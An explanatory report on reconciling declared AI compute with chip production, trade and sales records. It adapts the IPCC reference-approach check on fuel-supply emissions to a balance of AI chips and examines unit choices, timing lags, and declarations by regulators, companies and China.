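# Reconciling declared AI compute with chip production, sales and shipment data

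## How emissions inventories check reported fuel use against fuel supply

Training and running large AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built for this work, which data centres install by the thousand. Developers tell investors and regulators how much compute they have, and governments announce national totals. Outsiders can seldom enter the data centres to count the chips, but manufacturers, vendors and customs offices keep their own records of chip production, sales and shipments, which often cross borders. The question is whether these records can confirm or refute a declared amount of compute.

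Governments already run this kind of check on carbon dioxide emissions. Under the sectoral approach, a country estimates its emissions by adding up the fuel that its power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burn. The reference approach uses no data from fuel users and instead works out how much fuel was available to burn from figures on mining, trade and storage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose guidelines countries follow in their inventories, recommends doing both and comparing the results. *Reference Approach* (Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues, 2006), a chapter of those guidelines, breaks the supply-side calculation into five steps.

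### From fuel supply to carbon dioxide

The calculation starts with apparent consumption, the amount of each fuel that a country must have used in a year, given what came in and what went out:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock change

International bunkers are the fuel that ships and aircraft take on for journeys abroad. Stock change is positive when stocks grow, because stockpiled fuel has not yet been burnt.

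Each term needs its own record, and a term without one has to be estimated. Ukraine kept no record of aviation bunker fuel, according to the *Report of the review of the initial report of Ukraine* (2007), an expert review of its national inventory arranged by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The government had at first treated all its jet fuel as domestic. When the reviewers objected, it used the average split between domestic and international use in Belarus, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Poland. This assigned 94% of the fuel to international flights and cut Ukraine's estimate for domestic aviation in 1990 by 91%.

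A country counts the crude oil it pumps or imports but not the petrol it refines, because the crude already contained the petrol's carbon. It then adds the petrol it imports and subtracts the petrol it exports. A large exporter of petrol will therefore show negative apparent consumption for petrol, which correctly removes carbon that was counted as part of the crude oil.

The next two steps convert tonnes of fuel into energy, and energy into carbon. Inventories convert to energy first because a tonne of poor coal holds much less carbon than a tonne of good coal, while the carbon per unit of heat varies little. Most of the risk of error is therefore in the heating value. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (Liu, Zheng and Zhang, 2018) gives Chinese coal a heating value of 20.95 gigajoules (GJ) a tonne, against a global average of 29.3 GJ in UN data. An analyst who applied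 the UN average to Chinese coal would overstate its carbon by 40%, even if the tonnage were correct.

The fourth step subtracts carbon that does not belong under fuel combustion, which the IPCC calls "excluded carbon". Some of it stays in products, such as the bitumen in roads. Some is emitted but counted elsewhere in the inventory. For example, steelworks use coke to remove oxygen from iron ore, and the guidelines class the resulting emissions as industrial. The last step adjusts for carbon left in soot and ash, which is assumed to be zero by default, and converts the result to carbon dioxide by multiplying by 44/12, the ratio of the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule to that of a carbon atom.

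This check relies on the conservation of carbon. Carbon that enters an economy must be emitted, stay there in a product or stockpile, or be exported. If a country's reported emissions are too low, the rest of the carbon must have gone somewhere, and others can look for it.

In a hypothetical example for coal, a country mines 50 million tonnes in one year, imports 12 million, exports 4 million and adds 3 million to its stocks. Ships no longer take on coal as fuel, so bunkers are zero. The coal yields 20 GJ per tonne and contains 26 kg of carbon per GJ. The country's steelworks use coke containing 2.6 million tonnes of carbon.

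| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent consumption | 50 + 12 − 4 − 0 − 3 | 55 million tonnes of coal |
| Energy | 55 million tonnes × 20 GJ | 1,100 million GJ |
| Carbon | 1,100 million GJ × 26 kg | 28.6 million tonnes of carbon |
| Excluded carbon | 28.6 − 2.6 | 26.0 million tonnes of carbon |
| Carbon dioxide | 26.0 × 1 × 44/12 | 95.3 million tonnes of CO2 |

### Comparing the two totals

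Suppose the same country's power stations, factories and homes report burning coal that emits 93.0 million tonnes of CO2. The supply-side figure is 2.5% higher. The difference corresponds to about 1.2 million tonnes of coal, which power stations might have bought and stockpiled rather than burnt. If the statisticians had forgotten to subtract the coke, the difference would have been 12.8%, even though the country's actual emissions were the same.

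GHG Management Institute's *CRF Tables*, a lesson from a course on inventories, explains that the reporting format industrialised countries used before the Paris Agreement called for a written explanation of any difference above 2%. The convention's secretariat checked for this when a submission arrived, using a form that has a column for differences of more than 2%, as shown in UNFCCC's *Annual status report of GHG inventory of Ukraine* (2009). The Paris Agreement's reporting rules, which governments adopted in 2018 as decision 18/CMA.1, keep the comparison. Under these rules, each country "should" compare its national estimate with the reference approach and publish the result in its inventory report, a weaker requirement than the "shall" used for binding duties. The paragraph on the comparison gives no percentage.

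Two per cent is a strict threshold. Treanton and colleagues describe a typical gap as 5% or less of the total carbon flows. They also report expert opinion that the supply figures for a given fuel are uncertain by about ±5% in countries with well-developed statistics and about ±10% elsewhere. A government can therefore exceed the 2% threshold without having misreported anything, but it must then find out why the numbers differ. Whether a gap of a given size could be due to chance is a separate statistical question.

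The direction of a gap also helps explain it. In theory, supply should slightly exceed reported combustion, making the reference approach an upper bound, because some carbon leaks from pipelines and mines before anyone can burn it. Unrecorded consumption widens this gap. Reported combustion above supply is harder to explain. Either users drew down stocks that the statisticians did not track, or one of the counts is wrong. Treanton and colleagues advise compilers to investigate even small differences if they point the same way year after year, since random error would not produce that pattern.

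Domestic fuel supply is especially hard to estimate for large exporters. Suppose a country produces 100 units of a fuel and exports 90, with each figure accurate to ±5%. If the two errors are independent, the estimate of the 10 units left at home has an error of about ±6.7 units, which makes it close to useless even though both records are fairly accurate.

### New Zealand and Ukraine

In the 2004 inventory that New Zealand submitted for UNFCCC review, the sectoral figure for CO2 was 1.4% below the reference figure, so it would have passed a 2% test on the total alone. By fuel, the differences were 0.9% for liquids, −4.4% for solids and 7.4% for gas. The total difference stayed under 2% because the errors for solids and gas partly cancelled. If a positive sign means that supply was the larger figure, as the total implies, the country reported burning coal with more carbon in it than its supply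 could account for, and less gas than was supplied.

The differences in energy were much larger, and all positive: 9.9% for liquids, 25.9% for solids and 35.8% for gas. Feedstock is probably the reason. New Zealand makes methanol from natural gas and steel with coal, and it took both into account when it calculated carbon but may not have done so in the energy columns. The reviewers do not give this as the cause, and asked only for further efforts to reconcile the two methods. The inventory treated virtually all of the coal at the steelworks as a raw material, but officials told the reviewers during their visit that some of it was used to produce energy and that they had no data on how much.

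Ukraine had the same problem on a larger scale. For 1990, its two approaches differed by only −1.0% in emissions and 0.4% in fuel. For 2004, they differed by 11.0% in emissions and 6.0% in fuel, according to UNFCCC. GHG Management Institute's *Review Report for Ukraine*, a teaching text for reviewers, gives the same 11.0% for emissions but 40.5% for fuel. It explains that Ukraine's apparent consumption still included feedstocks and other fuel not intended for burning, while its sectoral figure did not.

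The two fuel figures, 40.5% and 6.0%, appear to conflict. The most likely explanation is that 40.5% is the raw difference and 6.0% is what remained after someone subtracted the non-energy fuel, but neither text connects them. The published review is the better source for the official figure. If that explanation is right, most of the gap came from an error of definition, not from hidden fuel. It does not explain the 11.0% figure, which is the same in both accounts. The teaching text suggests that this figure comes from mistakes in the underlying statistical forms, while the published review only asks Ukraine to investigate.

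The close agreement for 1990 is less meaningful than it seems. Ukraine took its data on fuel use in stationary plant from a Soviet-era energy balance for that year, and from separate statistical forms for 1998 onwards. In an energy balance, statisticians have already tried to make supply match use, so two totals derived from the same balance could hardly differ by much.

### China's coal

In China, the count of coal supply was itself in doubt, whereas the dispute in those two countries was about what happened to the fuel after it entered the economy. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compares two estimates of China's emissions for 2010, one from national energy statistics and one from adding up 30 provinces. The provincial total was 9,084 million tonnes of CO2, 18% more than the national figure of 7,693 million. The difference was about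 as much as Japan emitted in a year, and coal accounted for 71% of it.

The National Bureau of Statistics, which publishes both the national and provincial figures, attributed the mismatch to the different factors that regions use to convert fuels into standard units. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing the figures in physical tonnes, which need no conversion. The gap remained, and for coal it was wider. The provincial total for raw coal was 3,910 million tonnes, 24% more than the national figure of 3,163 million.

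The provinces' own figures did not balance either. For 2009, they recorded a combined consumption of 3,512 million tonnes of raw coal and a supply, including imports, of 2,990 million. The gap of 522 million tonnes is too large to be credibly explained by a drawdown of stocks. Guan and colleagues think that small mines missing from official statistics may largely explain it. Small firms produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, and many lacked records or staff qualified to report. The government had ordered many small mines to close since the late 1990s, but some had reopened or moved.

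Incentives also distorted the figures, in opposite directions. Beijing judged local officials on economic growth, so they had reason to report energy use that matched inflated output. The central government had promised to make energy use 20% more efficient between 2006 and 2010, which created an incentive to report low coal use. It is unclear how much of the gap is coal missing from the national count and how much is coal invented in the provincial one. Some coal was certainly missing, since Guan and colleagues cite satellite data that showed significant under-reporting of both coal production and use, and Liu and colleagues report that the government later raised its figures for total coal consumption for 2002 to 2013. Revisions in 2005 and 2010 adjusted the national totals but did not reconcile them with the provincial totals.

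Liu and colleagues nonetheless prefer supply-side data. They estimate the error in China's production and trade data at within 2%, compared with differences of more than 20% in the final consumption data. Their recalculated apparent consumption is between 3% below and 2% above the government's revised figures. This is a fair argument that apparent consumption is the better of two official series, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because Chinese authorities compile both the production data and the revised consumption data, and both may omit the same mines.

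Agreement on the total has since improved, at least between researchers. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) compares two inventories for 2019 to 2022 and finds a small difference in the national total but systematic differences for individual provinces. The problem seen in New Zealand, where the total was sound but its parts were not, therefore remains.

### Three conditions

The same formula with chips in place of fuel gives a chip balance. Comparing that balance with a declaration is of little use unless the supply count is complete, the two figures come from independent sources, and the losses between supply and use are known.

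Completeness matters most when the aim is to catch someone under-declaring, because uncounted supply lowers the supply total and hides the gap that the check should find. China's provincial statistics revealed the uncounted mines only because they included the coal that was burned. If statisticians had missed both the small mines and their customers, the supply and use figures would have matched.

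The two methods are less independent than they seem. The IPCC allows compilers who lack access to national energy statistics to use international ones, but those statistics also come from the countries themselves. Trade data are easier to check independently because the country at the other end of the shipment keeps its own figures. Satellites provide another source of data that does not depend on the reporting country.

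Estimates of emissions from coal also depend on assumptions about losses. Several international datasets assume that all the carbon in coal oxidises. Chinese tests on 135 combustion technologies found an average of 94%, and Liu and colleagues subtract a further 2% for coal lost between the mine and the furnace. Two defensible estimates for the same tonne of coal can therefore differ by about eight percentage points, four times the difference that governments had to explain.

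## Writing a balance for AI chips

Apparent consumption covers a single year, because a country burns most of its fuel soon after buying it. AI chips stay in service for years, so a chip balance has to add up the supply of every year since the oldest working chips left the factory. For a country on a given date:

installed chips = cumulative production + cumulative imports − cumulative exports − chips in warehouses − retired chips

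| Term | Meaning | Counterpart for fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Chips in the country's data centres that are ready to run work, whoever owns them | Apparent consumption |
| Cumulative production | Finished AI chips that factories in the country have made since the count began | Production |
| Cumulative imports | Chips that have entered the country, loose or inside servers | Imports |
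| Cumulative exports | Chips that have left it, including imported chips sent on to another country | Exports |
| Chips in warehouses | Chips in the country that nobody has installed yet | Stock change |
| Retired chips | Chips that have failed or that their owners have removed for good | None |

Since the other terms are totals over all past years, the compiler subtracts all the chips in warehouses on that date, not the change over the year. Smuggled chips belong under imports, although customs records will omit them.

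The people compiling a balance also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went on sale in late 2024, each hold two processor dies in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the supply of computing power, points out that he was counting dies, so the company had shipped three million packages. A balance that counted production in dies and exports in packages would overstate the number of chips left in the country.

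ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, builds a balance of this kind in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. It puts legal purchases from foreign vendors at about 460,000 H100e, smuggled chips at 452,000 and Chinese-made chips at 904,000, or 1.8 million in all. It then adds about 1.0 million H100e in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet, for a total of 2.8 million.

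Under the formula above, those remote chips count toward the countries where they are located. If Beijing declared the compute on its territory, the correct comparison would be with 1.8 million, and an auditor who used 2.8 million would find a large gap that did not exist. ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that are in warehouses or have burnt out, so even the smaller total is closer to the number of chips supplied than the number installed.

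### What a developer has available

Companies rent chips from one another on a large scale, so a developer's balance needs terms for renting:

available chips = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

Chips owned are those that belong to the developer or its parent company, in any country, after the same deductions for warehoused and retired chips. Chips rented from others are in another company's data centre and run the developer's work under contract. Chips rented to others are in the developer's data centre and run another company's work under contract. A developer that owns 100,000 chips, rents 80,000 from others and rents out 20,000 has 160,000 available. Short rentals count in proportion to their length, so 10,000 chips rented for three months add 2,500 to the year's average.

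Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs, for its AI laboratory and other products, and rents some to outside customers such as the developer Anthropic. If Google declared all of its TPUs and Anthropic declared the ones it rents, a regulator adding up the declarations would count the rented chips twice. If every company subtracts the chips it rents out, the total equals the number of chips owned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate datasets for chips sold, owned and used. An auditor needs these separate datasets because chips sold to one company are often used by another.

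### From chips to operations

A tonne of coal burns once, so the amount supplied nearly fixes the amount of carbon dioxide. A chip performs operations for as long as it runs and none while it sits idle. A chip balance therefore bounds capacity, but it can only cap the amount of computing done:

maximum operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second in the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of that rate that a real workload achieves. Time is in seconds.

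This example uses a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about the size Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4 model. It assumes that each H100 delivers an effective 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the chip's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time needed | 5×10²⁶ ÷ 4×10¹⁴ | 1.25×10¹² chip-seconds |
| Length of the run | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | 7.8×10⁶ seconds |
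| Chips needed | 1.25×10¹² ÷ 7.8×10⁶ | about 160,000 H100s |

The same run would take about 40,000 H100s if it lasted a year.

An auditor can use the cap to refute a claim that is too large. Suppose a developer with 50,000 H100s says it completed this run in 90 days. At the assumed rate, its chips could have performed only 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the claim. The developer might reply that its engineers achieved better utilisation, but even 100% of the 16-bit peak gives only 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP. It might also say it trained with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is twice as high. The claim would then require 65% utilisation, which is below the physical limit, though the chips would have to run at more than three times the assumed rate. The auditor therefore needs to know which number format the developer used before calling the claim impossible. The developer cannot dispute a cap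 that assumes 100% utilisation in the fastest usable format, but that cap is loose. Assuming lower utilisation tightens the cap but lets the developer dispute the assumption.

A claim that is too small is much harder to refute. A developer with 160,000 H100s could perform about 2×10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for four such runs. If it declares one, the chip count doesn't show whether it spent the other nine months serving customers, running experiments, training a second model in secret or leaving the chips idle. Unused chip time, unlike unburned coal, leaves nothing for an inspector to measure. Supply records can therefore expose undeclared chips, but not undeclared work on declared ones.

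### The choice of unit

Chips differ in computing power far more than coal differs in heating value, so a balance across several chip models needs a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, uses the H100 equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides each model's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations by that of the H100. "Dense" excludes the higher rates that vendors quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Google's TPU v7 is rated at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

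Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that leading developers now use it widely, both to train models and to run finished ones (inference). The number format usually matters little, since most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on chip specifications, which can differ from real performance.

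Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023, and sold it there until April 2025. ChinaTalk counts 1,495,352 H20s in China and converts them to 223,658 H100 equivalents, or 0.15 each. Yet ChinaTalk also describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at inference.

Arithmetic is only one of the things that can slow inference down. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost and speed of inference with four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Nvidia's specifications give the H20 a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the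 standard server version of the H100. Measured by memory bandwidth alone, China's H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e figure. A government could truthfully declare either number, though neither suits every workload.

For some chips, even the specification is uncertain. In the data behind *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI estimates shipments of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 100,000 chips in one quarter of early 2024, with a 90% interval of 87,500 to 125,000. The top of that range is 1.4 times the bottom, and the ratio grows to 1.7 after conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) because the conversion factor is also uncertain.

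In November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to chip sales. It reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

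An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), reports that the comparison covers all chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in inference capacity. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. On this workload, one Nvidia GB300 chip equals eight older H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak arithmetic capacity.

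The index is also calculated from specifications and ignores software quality. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The comparison between chips still holds if the others fall short by the same proportion, but one test of one chip cannot show whether they do. The index also covers only one kind of workload, and a chip's rating could change with shorter texts or smaller models.

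H100e is the more natural unit for a claim about training, because the size of a training run is measured in operations. It can mislead badly for a claim about how many users a developer can serve. It is safest to keep the balance in numbers of each chip model and convert to H100e only at the end. Physical tonnes served the same purpose in the dispute over China's coal. If a developer declares only a total in H100e, an auditor cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from missing chips or from a different conversion table.

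### Timing and lifetime

A balance compiled from sales will normally exceed the number of chips running on the same date. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and many of these are not yet online. The faster sales grow, the larger the gap this delay creates. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate holds steady, the cumulative total grows at the same rate. With a lag of one quarter between sale and installation, the installed total would then be 2.5^(−0.25), or about 80%, of the total sold. About a fifth of the computing power in the sales record would not yet be installed, even if nobody had hidden any chips.

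For a country with a million H100e on record, that allowance comes to about 200,000 H100e, more than the 160,000 H100s in the training example. An auditor who accepts "still in the warehouse" as an explanation without checking could miss enough chips for one of the largest training runs.

Smaller mismatches in dates matter too. At this rate of growth, the total rises by 2%, the old threshold for carbon inventories, in about eight days. Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and a one-month mismatch would change the total by 7% if left uncorrected. Epoch AI corrects for it by assuming that sales were even within each quarter, which is only roughly true when sales are rising.

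Chip retirement has had much less effect. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, and its database does not subtract retired chips. If shipped capacity grows by a steady factor of 2.5 a year, chips more than four years old make up 2.5^(−4), or 2.6%, of all the capacity ever shipped. Even if every chip failed after exactly three years, the loss would be only 6.4%.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates support this. Its entries for 2022 add up to about 0.28 million H100e, or 1.4% of the roughly 20 million that ChinaTalk quotes as Epoch AI's cumulative total. The 2022 entries omit Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but those companies would need to have sold many times more than Nvidia to change the conclusion. Old chips make up a larger share of a balance that counts units, because each one is less powerful, and the 2022 entries represent about 870,000 chips.

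The world average can also be wrong for a particular country. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 197,789 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted exports of the chip in October 2022. Those chips make up about 14% of the capacity that China has bought legally from abroad, and all of them are now more than four years old. A country cut off from new chips has an older stock, so ignoring retirements would overstate its capacity by more than the world average suggests.

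Both calculations depend on rapid growth:

| Yearly growth of the total | Reduction from a one-quarter lag | Share more than three years old | Share more than four years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 25.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 times | 20.5% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 times | 15.9% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 times | 9.6% | 29.6% | 19.8% |
| 1.2 times | 4.5% | 57.9% | 48.2% |

The top row uses Epoch AI's estimate of average growth in total capacity since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025, and at that rate the reduction from a one-quarter lag would be 24%. The reduction also depends on the unit used. If inference capacity grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, the same lag reduces it by about 32%.

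If growth slows, time lags become a smaller source of error than scrapped chips. Suppose sales level off after years of 2.5-fold annual growth. Four years later, a one-quarter lag would affect only about 5% of all chips ever shipped, while chips more than four years old would make up 21%. The date on a declaration would matter less, and an auditor would need records of when owners scrapped their chips.

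## What developers and states declare about their compute

Developers and governments describe their compute as the operations used to train one model, the number of chips, the electrical power of their data centres, or a national total. Even a chip count usually lacks a detail that an auditor needs to compare it with a chip balance.

| Declaration | Usual source | What an auditor needs to know first |
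|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Developers, reporting to regulators | Chip model, number format, utilisation, length of the run, and whether the total includes fine-tuning |
| Chips | Developers, speaking to the public | Chip model, what counts as one chip, date, owned or rented, installed or on order |
| Power | Developers, speaking to investors | Chip model, whole site or computers only, date, owned or rented, running or planned |
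| National total | Governments | Number format, types of facility, date, and whether unfinished or idle sites count |

### Reports that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to report training compute. Since August 2025, developers that release a general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to document the computing resources used to train it, including the number of operations and the training time. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027. Developers give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and the regulators keep them confidential. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

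The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate their training compute from their chips, using the formula given earlier, with a margin of error of 30%. For the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, that margin alone would put the number of H100s between about 110,000 and 210,000. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice is more useful to an auditor because it also includes training time in chip-days. The example run would take 14.5 million H100-days, and dividing that by the run's 90 days gives about 160,000 chips without assuming a utilisation rate. But the form covers only the chips that trained one model.

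California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Neither document has to include a compute figure, so an outsider learns only that the developer has crossed the threshold. Reaching it would take about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at the rate assumed earlier. New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties start on 1 January 2027, also uses training compute mainly to decide which developers it covers.

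The United States came closest to collecting figures on capacity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone acquiring, building or holding a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak or 100,000 at their 16-bit peak, and the order did not specify which precision to use. The department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

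No US federal law, and no law in the EU, California or New York, requires a developer to declare its total compute. EU energy rules do require the owner or operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report its power capacity. Because the report comes from the owner or operator, it does not show which developer uses the chips inside.

### What companies volunteer

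Companies rarely publish how many Nvidia chips they buy, according to Epoch AI. Meta is an exception. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, during the year. It aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of the year, counting its other chips.

Meta never confirmed that it had reached this goal. The research firm Omdia estimated in late 2024 that Meta had bought 224,000 Hopper chips that year, a third fewer than planned. This single outside estimate does not prove that Meta fell short, and other chips could have made up the difference. But an auditor who entered 600,000 as Meta's installed total for 2024 would be recording a plan as if it were installed hardware.

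In July 2025, Elon Musk said that 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s, were training xAI's Grok models at its Colossus 1 site, and that the first of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would start running at Colossus 2 within weeks. The second number therefore describes mostly chips still to come. Musk added that cloud providers handled inference, so his figures left out the chips that xAI rented to serve its users. The unit is also ambiguous, because GB200 is Nvidia's name for a module with two Blackwell GPUs and a central processor, but people often use it for a single GPU. If Musk meant modules, the 550,000 would contain 1.1 million GPUs.

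Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. The one million figure is an upper limit on future access to another company's chips, so the chips belong under "chips rented from others" in Anthropic's balance, and only as they become available.

OpenAI has stated both its planned and its past compute in gigawatts. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of systems, the first due in the second half of 2026. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Her figures are more useful for reconciliation with chip data because they describe past compute.

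They still need a date, because if capacity grew steadily through 2025 at the rate her figures imply, the year-end level would be about 1.7 times the year's average. The number of chips also depends on what the power figure covers. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million of them. If the figure covers only the computing equipment, the same power would run more. Newer chips do more work per watt, so power alone does not determine computing capacity.

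### China's official total

China's government publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), meaning computing capacity for AI. The latest figure is 2,592 exaFLOP/s (EFLOPS in Chinese sources) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Xie Cun, a bureau director at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), announced the figure on 20 October. Zhou and Zhao reported it in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) ("China's intelligent computing power reaches 2,592 EFLOPS") but did not give the number format.

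The format is almost certainly 16-bit. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) labels the figure for the end of June, 2,185 exaFLOP/s, as FP16, the usual abbreviation for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, uses the same label for the March figure, and Gao (2026) uses it for the figure for the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision, the September total equals the peak capacity of about 2.6 million H100s.

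Older figures use a different scale. The ministry put intelligent computing power at 90 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). An article from the Digital China Summit (2025), a government-backed conference, gives the ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 as 748 exaFLOP/s. Actual capacity could not have grown eightfold in three months.

The likely explanation is that the ministry switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. AI chips have special circuits for short number formats, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot use, so 16-bit arithmetic is faster by much more than the usual factor of two. Nvidia's V100 is about eight times faster in 16-bit than in ordinary 32-bit, and its A100 is 16 times faster. The published growth rates also imply a total of 789 for June 2025, which fits 748 in March but not 90 in December.

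| Date | Intelligent computing power (exaFLOP/s) | Change since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – |
| June 2025 | 789 (calculated from later growth) | 5% |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (calculated from later growth) | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% |

The official series jumped 51% at the end of 2025. Many data centres may have opened at once, or officials may have started to count facilities they had previously missed. The December figure also comes from a different agency, the National Data Administration. If wider coverage caused the jump, part of the recorded growth is chips that were already in the country.

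The 2025 article also says that the 748 exaFLOP/s made up 35% of China's total computing power, but the two figures can't be on the same scale, because that would leave nearly 1,400 exaFLOP/s for ordinary servers and supercomputers. According to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* ("China intends to quadruple the total performance of its AI systems by 2030"), the head of the data administration put the national total at over 3,100 exaFLOP/s in November 2026, which leaves only about 500 for those machines. The 35% probably comes from the older series, in which AI made up 90 of 280 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024.

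### Which facilities China counts

The October announcement does not list the facilities behind the total. The best guide is *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) ("Blue Book on Advanced Computing and the Computing Power Development Index") by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry. The Blue Book describes the total as the capacity of computing infrastructure and discusses it under three types of facility: data centres, intelligent computing centres and supercomputing centres. An intelligent computing centre has more than 500 AI cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. It is unclear whether the total includes smaller groups of AI servers in offices, universities and factories.

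CAICT also estimates computing power from the supply side. It multiplies the number of servers shipped in China each year by their average computing power and adds up the last six years. For the end of 2023 this gives 435 exaFLOP/s in 32-bit terms, compared with 230 in the ministry's count of facilities. China therefore already has rough counterparts to the reference and sectoral approaches, and the supply-side figure is 89% higher.

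The difference is probably larger for AI. CAICT attributes 289 exaFLOP/s to AI servers at the end of 2023, more than three times the ministry's 90 a year later. Some of those servers may have been in small server rooms or warehouses, but the conversion to 32-bit could explain as much of the gap. CAICT counts 1.14 million AI servers shipped in six years, an average of 254 trillion operations per second each. A server with eight A100s reaches only 156 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and many of the servers would have had weaker chips. CAICT probably scaled down 16-bit rates by its own factor, so the two AI figures may be in different units even though both appear to be 32-bit.

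The ministry is building a more direct data source. By the end of March 2026, a national monitoring platform had connected 1,370 of the 1,880 exaFLOP/s in the official total, CGTN reported. The other 27% must have come from other records. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. An auditor would want to know whether the platform detects the chips itself or relies on what operators enter.

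Installed capacity also differs from capacity in use. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Yan, 2026) gives the ministry's figure for utilisation across all computing facilities as 71.4%. This could mean the share of machines switched on or rented out, and neither share can serve as the utilisation rate when estimating how many operations the machines performed. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) ("Research Report on Enablement by AI Computing Infrastructure") finds that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned companies in particular need to deliver more value.

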